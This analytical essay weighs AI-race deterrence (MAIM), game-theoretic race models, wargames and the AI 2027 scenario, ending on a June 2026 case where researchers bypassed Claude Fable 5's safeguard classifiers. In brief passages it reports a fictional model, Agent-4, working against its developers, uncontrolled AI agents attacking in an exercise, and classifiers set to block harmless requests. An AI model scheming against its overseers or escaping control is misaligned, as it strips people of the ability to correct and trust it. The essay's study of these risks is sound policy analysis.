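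Three RAND analysts argued in March 2025 that comparing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to nuclear deterrence is misleading. In the Cold War each side threatened to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack first because of something its rival is building. The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is therefore a better test of MAIM than the Cold War stand-off. For MAIM to work, states must be able to detect and disable a rival's dangerous project, their threat to do so must be believable, and the conflict must stay limited.

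### Seeing the project

Large data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that satellites would easily spot a government compound built to develop superintelligence, and they expected spies to find out what went on inside.

The Chinese case shows that analysts can badly misjudge a weapons programme even when they can see its buildings. The United States had aerial photographs of China's uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou from September 1959, but five years later it still expected a plutonium bomb. Analysts can learn even less from the outside of a data centre, since the same chips can serve ordinary customers one week and train a new model the next.

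Attackers would also have to agree on what they are looking for. In a reply to critics later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that fully automated AI research could serve as the red line. This test is clearer than "a bid for dominance", but companies automate their research gradually, so two governments could honestly disagree about when a company had crossed the line.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. The belief does not have to be true. Under a policy like MAIM, American officials who believed in the missile gap might have attacked launch sites that were never going to hold missiles. A false report that China had stolen a leading American model could cause the same sort of mistake. Inspections would reduce the danger, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that AI systems could carry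 them out without revealing secrets to the other side, though they called this idea speculative.

### Disabling the project

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a developer could not protect a very large data centre. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground centre against hypersonic missiles. Building it underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the centre would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees.

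That may be true of any single data centre, but Israel's attacks in Iraq and Syria succeeded because each country had put its main effort into one site. Iran learned from this and spread its programme out. The United States and China have many data centres, run by different companies, and a developer that loses one can move its saved work to another. The United States could also replace a lost data centre more easily than China could, because it has far more computing power.

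Attacks on nuclear programmes mostly caused modest delays, but a modest delay would matter more in AI. If the best Chinese models are about seven months behind, an attack that delayed the leading American developer by three months would erase nearly half its lead. However, the attacker would have to repeat the attacks, and the Belfer Center brief questioned whether repeated strikes on a nuclear programme could be a lasting solution. China already trains models close to the frontier, so it is among the states that Braut-Hegghammer expected to rebuild quickly and with more determination after an attack.

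Defences against hacking could also improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to deterrence as a way to slow both sides down, warns that AI may make networks and buildings much easier to guard. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, states could threaten only missile strikes, and the stand-off would become dangerously unstable.

### Making the threat believable

Past cases give governments little reason to believe a threat to attack a nuclear-armed state's AI programme. In Fuhrmann's survey, only Iraq attacked a nuclear-armed country's nuclear site. It fired Scud missiles at Israel's reactor in 1991, when it was already at war with an American-led coalition. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, and some American officials called for attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but neither happened. Hendrycks and colleagues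 cited the American plans against China in the early 1960s as a sign of what frightened governments will contemplate, but Kennedy and Johnson did not attack China even before it had a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's results also suggest that an American threat to attack China would be more believable than a Chinese threat to attack the United States. The two countries fought each other in Korea, and China is authoritarian, so an American attack fits the pattern. A Chinese attack fits it less well, because every country without nuclear weapons that suffered an attack on its nuclear facilities was undemocratic. This is only a rough guide, since the data concern nuclear facilities and mostly much weaker targets.

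The 2009 study gives MAIM some support, because it found that states will accept serious consequences if they think a rival's weapon threatens their security. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to leave it defenceless might take risks that Kennedy did not. But it would have to be convinced of that before the superintelligence existed. Kennedy was very worried about the Chinese bomb, but his officials became less worried once someone had studied what it would change.

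Another difficulty is that the earlier attacks relied on secrecy. Israel did not warn Iraq or Syria, and Stuxnet worked only while the Iranians did not know about it. But deterrence requires the rival to know about the threat, and Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. A state could announce that it is willing to attack without saying how, but its rival might not believe it. If the state proved that it could attack, the rival could repair the weakness the attack would exploit.

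Public threats can also lead the target to protect its programme better rather than give it up. Israeli leaders threatened Iran for years, and Iran put an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw this problem and proposed agreements not to fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences. Such agreements would require governments to leave some of their most valuable property open to attack.

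### Keeping the conflict limited

Neither of the two Israeli raids led to a wider war. Iraq was fighting Iran in 1981 and did not hit back at the time. Syria bulldozed the remains of its reactor in 2007, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and few foreign leaders condemned the attack. Both countries were weaker than Israel and could have gained little by retaliating. Fuhrmann thought an Indian attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant, by contrast, might well have led to war.

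The Iranian case is less encouraging. The fighting in June 2025 ended within two weeks, but a much larger campaign followed the next year. President Trump said its aims included destroying Iran's missiles, sinking its navy and overthrowing its regime or at least its leaders. The United States and Iran were in conflict over many other things, so the 2025 strikes were not solely responsible for the later campaign. But they show that a limited attack may not settle the dispute that led to it.

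The United States and China could misread each other's less violent steps on the MAIM ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues put stealing a model's weights on the same step as covertly damaging a training run. A developer that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to look around, copy the weights or cause damage. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expects sabotage may mistake an accident for it. If it then retaliates, the other side will think it has been attacked without cause.

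### After a rival copies the weights

MAIM is a plan for stopping a project before it finishes, but a rival that has copied the weights already has the finished model. An attacker could not be confident of destroying every copy, because several terabytes fit on a few ordinary storage drives and the thief can keep spare copies in places that nobody else knows about. In 1991 the United States could not find all of Iraq's nuclear sites, even though buildings are much harder to hide than storage drives.

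An attacker could still damage the data centres that run the model. This would limit how many copies the thief could run at once, which matters a great deal if the thief wants to automate AI research. It would matter less for narrower work, such as looking for flaws in software, which the thief could do with a small number of chips spread over several places. Many of the obvious targets would also serve civilian customers.

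Theft might make the thief less anxious, because its rival no longer has the model to itself. That is one reason to count theft as sabotage, as the MAIM ladder does. But the developer's government has just lost its lead and has a strong reason to hurry the next model, perhaps by automating more of the research, and that could be the kind of project MAIM is supposed to deter. "Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes guarding weights and tracking chips, but mainly to keep AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. It says less about what to do when a superpower has already taken a copy.

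The nearest nuclear precedent is the US response to China's first nuclear test in October 1964. The United States accepted that China had the bomb and tried to slow further progress through trade controls. A government whose frontier model weights have been stolen could similarly restrict the thief's access to chips and protect the methods for building the next model. Unlike a bomb design, a stolen model loses much of its value within a year or two, so the government has less to gain from a risky attack on the copies.

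## Mathematical models: how information about a rival changes a race

In a mathematical model, a researcher can change what one side knows about the other and hold everything else fixed. Researchers can't do this with historical cases, because each happened only once. They can't observe, for example, what Kennedy would have done about China's bomb with better information. The models below come from game theory, the study of what rivals would do if each chose its best reply to the other.

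### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

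A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can easily win by cutting safety when µ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The simplest case has two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2.

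If neither team knows anything, each has an even chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s, so it gains sε/µ. But half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so it loses ε/2 on average. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/2. With µ = 2, both teams take every precaution and there is no risk.

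If both teams know that one leads by 0.2, the laggard will give up almost all its safety for a chance to win, because it gets nothing if it loses. Its score will then nearly equal its full capability. The leader must cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead, so it wins with an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could take every precaution and still win, but two random capabilities between 0 and 2 are less than 1 apart three-quarters of the time. These teams were taking every precaution before they learned each other's capabilities, so the information makes most races more dangerous and none safer.

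The same formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. The winner is therefore reckless only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare as µ grows. When the teams know both capabilities, a strong leader also takes risks if the other team is close behind. With less enmity, as in the last row, the team that is behind has less reason to take risks, and knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing one. More competitors usually increase the risk. With e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 percent, even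 if no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the case where a team doesn't know its own capability was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers test their models constantly, so the last two columns of the table are more relevant.

A theft of model weights narrows the real gap between rivals, and the leader learns this from a report of the theft. With e = 1, a lead that shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 80 percent. Information in this model is always correct, but a leader that believed a false report would cut its safety just as far, even though its lead had not shrunk.

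### When luck matters

In "Racing to the Precipice", the state with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in "Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races", allowed for luck by adding a number m, called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead in score improves a state's chance of winning. If state A's score is k_A and state B's is k_B, A wins with probability exp(m·k_A) / [exp(m·k_A) + exp(m·k_B)]. With a lead of 0.1, A's chance is 50 percent if m = 0, about 65 percent if m = 6 and almost 100 percent if m = 60.

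Races are generally more dangerous when decisiveness (m) is high, because each cut in safety then adds more to a state's chance of winning. Disclosing both sides' capabilities can make a race safer or riskier. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness and enmity are both high. In one example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge became riskier above about m = 6. When luck matters more, close rivals gain less from cutting safety and quickly restore their precautions.

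Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected it to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, as most frontier models are today. If they are right, news that a hostile rival has caught up would make the race more dangerous, while news that it is far behind would make the race less so.

The historical races they used to illustrate the model fit it less well. They attributed the American build-up during the missile gap years to a belief that the United States was behind. That belief was false, and the model does not allow for false beliefs. They also classed South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which assembled its first weapon in 1979, as a race in which the country was close behind a capable leader, but it is hard to see how it was close behind either superpower.

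Another version of the model is closer to a theft, because both states run the technology and either can cause a disaster. Each state then has less reason to be careful, since its rival's carelessness may cancel out its own precautions. If both states affect the risk of disaster equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows its own capabilities or its rival's, they may choose only half as much safety as when only the winner runs the technology.

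Other research suggests that a close race is not always the most dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so a theft could lead it to start. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Stafford and others that a wider gap is riskier between bitter enemies. A laggard that expects to lose everything may gamble, so a theft that let it catch up could make it more careful.

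In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind made human players more likely to choose unsafe development, which supports the idea of a desperate laggard. Two players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a game that lasted nine rounds on average. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and always paid more in that round. The player who finished ahead won a prize but also faced a risk of a setback. However, the players were individuals playing for small sums, and a government that is behind could also steal, gain time or negotiate.

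### Hidden programmes and preventive war

The disaster in these models is an accident, but a government might also start a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The usual explanation is that the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) credits Robert Powell with the standard demonstration that this problem can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other.

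Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. If they fight now, the stronger state can expect to win 80, or 60 after costs. If its rival arms first, the rival can expect 70 from a later war, or 50 after costs, so it will accept no less than 50 in a settlement. That would leave the other state at most 50, so it does better by fighting now. The rival would be willing to promise it 60 to avoid the war, but once armed it would have no reason to keep the promise.

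*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large shifts in power happen because a state decides to invest in weapons. If a state can see whether its rival is investing, the threat of attack deters the rival and there is no war. If the investment is hidden, the rival may hope to reveal the weapon only when it is too late to stop. The first state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. If it could be counted on to wait for proof, the rival would arm in secret. Some attacks will therefore hit a rival that was not arming. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely over weapons programmes that American inspectors later concluded Iraq had ended years before.

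Stealing a model is a hidden decision of this kind. But the argument also assumes that an attack would work, and an attacker has little hope of destroying every copy of stolen weights. Debs and Monteiro's warning therefore applies better to a secret project to train a new model, which needs a large data centre that an attacker could target. Their result for visible programmes is more encouraging for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects.

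*Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that uncertainty can also make war less likely. Most models of preventive war assume that states know in advance how power will shift. If states instead have to estimate this from past and present capabilities, wars still happen, but less often than the older models predict. The two results are compatible because not knowing whether a rival is secretly arming gives a state more reason to attack, while not knowing how much the new weapon would matter gives it less.

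Governments are very unsure how much advanced AI would matter. Patell and Guest note that an adversary may doubt that AI can give any country decisive power over others, that the United States is about to get such power, or that it would use that power to threaten the adversary's survival. An adversary that gave each of these claims a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would see a 12.5 percent chance that all three were true. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why partial reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. However, reassurance can wear off, because the officials who gave it may leave or change their minds.

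Nuclear weapons on both sides are one reason to doubt that AI will cause a preventive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction. This second reason will weaken if AI keeps improving and officials start to take the danger seriously.

### Whether rivals can stop together

Information also matters if rivals want to slow down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argued that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, worked out what two competing firms would need to know about each other to stop. They thought their model might also apply to the United States and China.

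In one model, two firms profit from advancing a technology, but every advance adds to the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. Either firm can stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gains from getting ahead, neither advances beyond a certain point. If each finds out only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps advancing and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes.

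If firms distrust each other, a modest improvement in intelligence about a rival could ruin an agreement to stop racing that a large improvement would support. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. The firms can agree to stop together if detecting a stop takes, on average, more than about 2.3 times the average time to a disaster during a race. If detection takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 times that long, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm prefers to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Below 0.56, it can be worthwhile for a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

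Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, considered firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms always race when the risk of disaster is low, and keep pace with safety research out of self-interest when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can keep its newest model private for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A government that knows its rival might be running a stolen model in secret has the same problem, since the rival's public models no longer show how far it has got.

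### Acting on an uncertain report

A government that receives a report of theft needs to know how likely the theft is and what benefits and drawbacks a response would have. The numbers in this example are invented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft, so nobody can calculate a real starting probability of theft from past cases.

Before any report, the government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has stolen its leading developer's weights. A report would appear 70 percent of the time when a theft has occurred and 10 percent of the time when none has. Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 involve a theft, and 70 of these produce a report. Of the 900 without a theft, 90 also produce a report. So 70 of the 160 reports are true, which makes the chance of theft given a report about 44 percent. Even a fairly reliable report is more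 likely to be false than true here, because theft was unlikely to begin with.

The government loses 20 by responding and averts 60 of the harm if the theft is real. Responding is therefore worthwhile on average if the probability of theft is above 20/60, or one-third. At 44 percent, responding averts an expected 26.25, for a net gain of 6.25. If the probability were 20 percent, it would avert an expected 12, for a net loss of 8. The decision also depends heavily on the starting probability. If that were 5 percent instead of 10, the same report would raise the probability of theft to only 27 percent, and the government should not act.

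Now suppose the response has a 25 percent chance of provoking retaliation that does 40 units of harm, whether or not the rival stole anything. This adds 10 units to the expected harm from responding.

| Chance that the theft is real | Net value without retaliation | Net value with possible retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −8 | −18 |
| 44% | +6.25 | −3.75 |
| 60% | +16 | +6 |

Acting now is worthwhile only if the theft is more likely than not to have happened. The harm could be greater if the accusation is false, because a rival that expects to be punished anyway has less reason not to steal.

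The government can also wait for a second piece of evidence. Suppose an independent investigation is as reliable as the first report. If it confirms the theft, the probability of theft rises from 44 to about 84 percent. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to about 21 percent, and the expected value of acting becomes negative. Waiting and acting only if the investigation confirms the theft has an expected value of about 11, compared with 6.25 for acting at once. Possible retaliation lowers these values to 7.5 and −3.75.

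Without retaliation, waiting is better as long as a delayed response still averts at least about 44 units of harm, compared with 60 for an immediate one. The effect of delay depends on the response. Closing accounts in the middle of a copying campaign is urgent, whereas a trade sanction probably works about as well a month later. The investigation also has to use independent sources, because five newspaper stories that rely on the same official are little better evidence than one.

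### Where real governments differ

The government in the example is a single decision-maker that bears all the consequences. In a real government, an intelligence chief who expects blame for missing a theft might count the averted harm as 120 instead of 60, and would want to act at a 17 percent chance of theft. A trade official who counts the cost of the response as 40 instead of 20 would wait until the chance reached 67 percent. The two could agree about the evidence and still give opposite advice. An office's interests can also shape its estimates, as they shaped the armed services' forecasts during the missile gap.

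Private firms develop the leading American models, which adds more decision-makers to the race. Patell and Guest point out that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival might therefore mistake a company's decision to speed up for government policy and respond to the wrong actor.

Governments also don't know the payoffs. If the response averted a harm of 45 instead of 60, acting on a 44 percent chance would no longer be worthwhile, and nobody can estimate the harm from a stolen model that precisely. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly how fast the danger grows with each advance, which no AI developer does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to superintelligence, explicitly assumes, without argument, that states are rational and well informed about what superintelligence could do.

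The reliability of a report can also change with a rival's behavior. The 10 percent rate of false reports does not account for rivals who spread them deliberately. Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have, and a state that wanted to seem level in AI could leak a false story of a successful theft. A rival that had stolen a model would try to hide it, making true reports rarer. Either kind of deception would make the calculated chance of theft inaccurate.

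"Racing to the Precipice" also models a race with one prize, which goes to the first team to finish. In practice, AI developers release new models every few months, and a developer that comes second still has customers and can catch up later. If there is no finishing line, a small lead is worth less, so there is less reason to cut back on safety to keep it. A single prize is more realistic if the first country to automate AI research would pull permanently ahead. The danger of telling a government that its rival has caught up therefore depends partly on whether the government believes that automating AI research first would bring a permanent lead.

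## Exercises and scenarios: what players and authors expect governments to do

In an exercise, people play officials and decide what to do about an invented crisis. In a written scenario, the authors make the decisions for every side. Both can include things that mathematical models leave out, such as a company that exaggerates its results or a president who puts off a decision.

### Intelligence Rising

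Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition to build advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game typically has four teams, which represent technology firms and governments such as the United States and China. The teams choose policies and research projects, and facilitators decide how uncertain actions turn out. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues drew general lessons from 43 games run over four years.

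Technology firms usually ended up in a race. They told governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. Axios reported that the game's developers have become more worried about this. Players also tried to collect as many chips and researchers and as much data as they could. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it, and made relations between the teams less stable.

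Teams reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. Games that ended well almost always depended on cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete.

These lessons come from the facilitators' experience, so they are a poor guide to how often players stole a model, sabotaged a rival or signed an agreement. The facilitators also influenced what happened. Their finding about chips resembles the record of attacks on nuclear programmes, which mostly caused modest delays. But if facilitators decide how much damage a disruption does, the resemblance may exist only because they expected modest delays too.

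### RAND's exercises

RAND runs exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. They use its "The Day After" format, which RAND had used to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to cyberattacks in 1995, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 two-hour sessions of nine AGI scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in all, or about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

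*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that begins with a report about a rival. Players advised the American president, and a facilitator acted as national security adviser. The players first learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed that it had already crossed the threshold to AGI and asked the government for help.

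The players had to judge both claims without being able to test them. The Chinese programme was only a plan, like Japan's Fifth Generation project, and the American company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data. They disagreed about China, largely because they had different beliefs about AGI. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about AI endangering humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

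Better intelligence about the Chinese programme would not have settled this disagreement. In 1949, Lewis Strauss and Oppenheimer's committee likewise drew opposite conclusions about the hydrogen bomb after the same Soviet test.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. At each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the second round, they had to deal with a competing open-weight model as capable as the first model. Restricting one company's model would then achieve little, because anyone could download the other.

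In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, states and other groups compete to obtain biological weapons with the help of AI. RAND ran the scenario ten times with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better monitoring of proliferation and stronger counterintelligence among the capabilities a government would need. Both would also help against model theft.

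### When players do not know who attacked

The Republic of Agora (2025) published an account of games in which players responded to cyberattacks. The less certain players were that a government was responsible, the more slowly and tentatively they acted. One player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". An attacker therefore benefits from doubt about who is responsible, though a slow response is not always a mistake.

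The attacker may not be a state. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, run four times, in which the attack came from AI agents that nobody controlled. A government that quickly retaliated against China would have hit the wrong target.

In July 2026 CSIS, a Washington research centre, ran an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan. Members of two US House committees played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 past Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. According to CSIS's account, *Red Kraken*, each side divided tokens among ten possible targets, such as ports and logistics software, and won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The members of Congress spread their tokens widely, while the agent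 concentrated its attacks on ports and on software that they had left undefended.

CSIS concluded that a trained agent could mimic Beijing effectively, but the exercise can't establish this because nobody knows what Beijing would have done in the same crisis. The agent's success also depended partly on the scoring rule, which rewarded an attacker for concentrating its tokens when the defender spread its own out.

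### The theft in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and is about an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

In *AI 2027*, China sends all its new AI chips during 2026, including smuggled ones, to one enormous data centre, which holds about 10 percent of the world's computing power for AI. DeepCent still falls behind because OpenBrain is using AI to speed up its research. Chinese intelligence officers think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security. They must decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one.

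Early in 2027, OpenBrain shows the US government its new model, Agent-2. The president's staff give him options ranging from doing nothing to nationalising the company. He only adds security requirements to its defence contract, and these come too late to stop Chinese spies and hackers from copying Agent-2's weights in February.

An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network notices an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. They immediately recognise it as the work of a state. The government adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, mainly to prevent another theft. The president authorises retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little damage because China has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, while DeepCent works to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

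The theft becomes important again that autumn, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. DeepCent is only about two months behind, so some members fear that any delay will let China win. Without the theft, the committee would probably have had more time to investigate.

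*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee continues with quick fixes and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows development and replaces Agent-4 with safer models. The government also gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, which helps the company stay ahead of China despite the slowdown. America's larger supply of chips thus partly makes up for the theft.

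In AI 2027, nobody in the White House has to weigh an anonymous report, a disputed attribution or the possibility that no theft occurred, which would be the hardest part of a real case. One co-author later said that, at the time of writing, it was a toss-up whether China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. If it had, the American lead in the story might have disappeared, and slowing down would have been even harder to defend.

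*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later story from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, also has China steal a model called Agent-2. At the time of the theft, DeepCent is more than six months behind, and China has spies in every leading American AI company. Both stories come from the same group, so they are not independent evidence that such a theft is likely.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for security

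Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had warned of such a theft a year earlier. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that American AI companies were badly protected against Chinese spies. He considered protecting training methods more urgent than protecting weights, because he expected researchers to discover the most important methods within a year or two. He thought weights would become critical once a model could automate AI research. He also thought companies would need the government's help to keep out a determined state, and that they had to start at once because the work would take years.

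Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead so that it could slow down and work on safety at the most dangerous moment. A theft would eliminate that lead. The committee in *AI 2027* faces this problem, and "Racing to the Precipice" gives the idea some theoretical support, since the leader in its model takes fewer risks when its rival is far behind.

But a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. OpenBrain was ahead before the theft and used its lead to go faster. The lead also depends on more than security, since Chinese companies have come within about seven months of the best American models without any publicly confirmed theft of weights.

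Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and thought this was necessary to protect the technology and stay ahead of China. In *AI 2027*, closer government involvement does not guarantee a safe outcome, because the same officials on the same committee can choose either of the scenario's two endings.

### The scenario and events so far

The theft in *AI 2027* takes place in February 2027, so nobody can yet compare that part with real events. Some earlier parts were roughly right, including China's shortage of computing power and the American government's interest in guarding models against theft. Both were fairly easy to predict, because the chip shortage already existed when *AI 2027* was written and it was reasonable to expect a government to protect technology with military uses.

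In the story, the US government retaliates after China steals the weights of a model that OpenBrain has not released. In reality, American officials acted without any publicly confirmed theft, first accusing Chinese companies of distillation and then restricting foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The dispute was mostly about models that companies were already offering to customers. A plan based on the story would prepare officials for the theft of weights but not for distillation.

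The story may also have influenced the government it describes. Vice President J. D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. If officials later act as the story predicted, they may partly be following its advice or trying to avoid its worse ending.

### What exercises and scenarios can and cannot show

An exercise can reveal what is missing from a government's response. Players who have to advise a president within two hours soon find out whether anyone in the room can judge a company's claim about its model. The theft in *AI 2027* illustrates how a government may order better security too late for the company to install it. Officials can act on either lesson without knowing how likely the scenario is.

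Exercises can't show how likely a government is to choose a particular response. In Two Moonshots, the players discussed options that their simulated staff had prepared, so the designers had already influenced the choice. Running the scenario more often would show more reliably how players respond to it, but not whether it resembles a real crisis. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on a full-day exercise held with the Canadian government in 2025, called for immediate action partly on the grounds that its most challenging scenarios were becoming more plausible. An exercise can help officials prepare for those scenarios, but judging whether they are becoming more plausible requires evidence from outside the exercise.

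The players are not a random sample of officials either. People who volunteer for an exercise about AGI probably take the idea more seriously than colleagues who decline. Players also don't face the real consequences of ordering an attack on a data centre, which may make attacks more common in games than in real life. Kennedy's advisers spent months discussing an attack on China's nuclear plants, but he never ordered one.

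Adding detail to a written scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11 percent chance. When Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, his median forecast for AGI was 2028, so he thought the story was more likely to be too early than too late.

Designers could run two versions of the same exercise, telling a randomly chosen half of the groups that a rival had definitely stolen a model and the other half that it had probably done so, then count how many in each half recommended sabotage. This would measure how much doubt about a report changes the advice people give, which players' recollections of a single version cannot show. It would still not predict what a president would do.

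## Observed case: the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. A day later it barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's statements, three government letters and many press reports document the decision almost hour by hour, but officials have published very little of the evidence behind it.

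### Two versions of one model

Anthropic had released an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in April only to selected companies and institutions. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, they could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers exploited them. Anthropic claimed that the model had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly thirty years (The Indian Express, *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*). By early June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

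That spring, the press reported that an online group had used Mythos Preview without permission. The incident did not involve theft of the model's weights. Every firm that joins a programme like Glasswing adds employees and contractors whose logins an outsider might use.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

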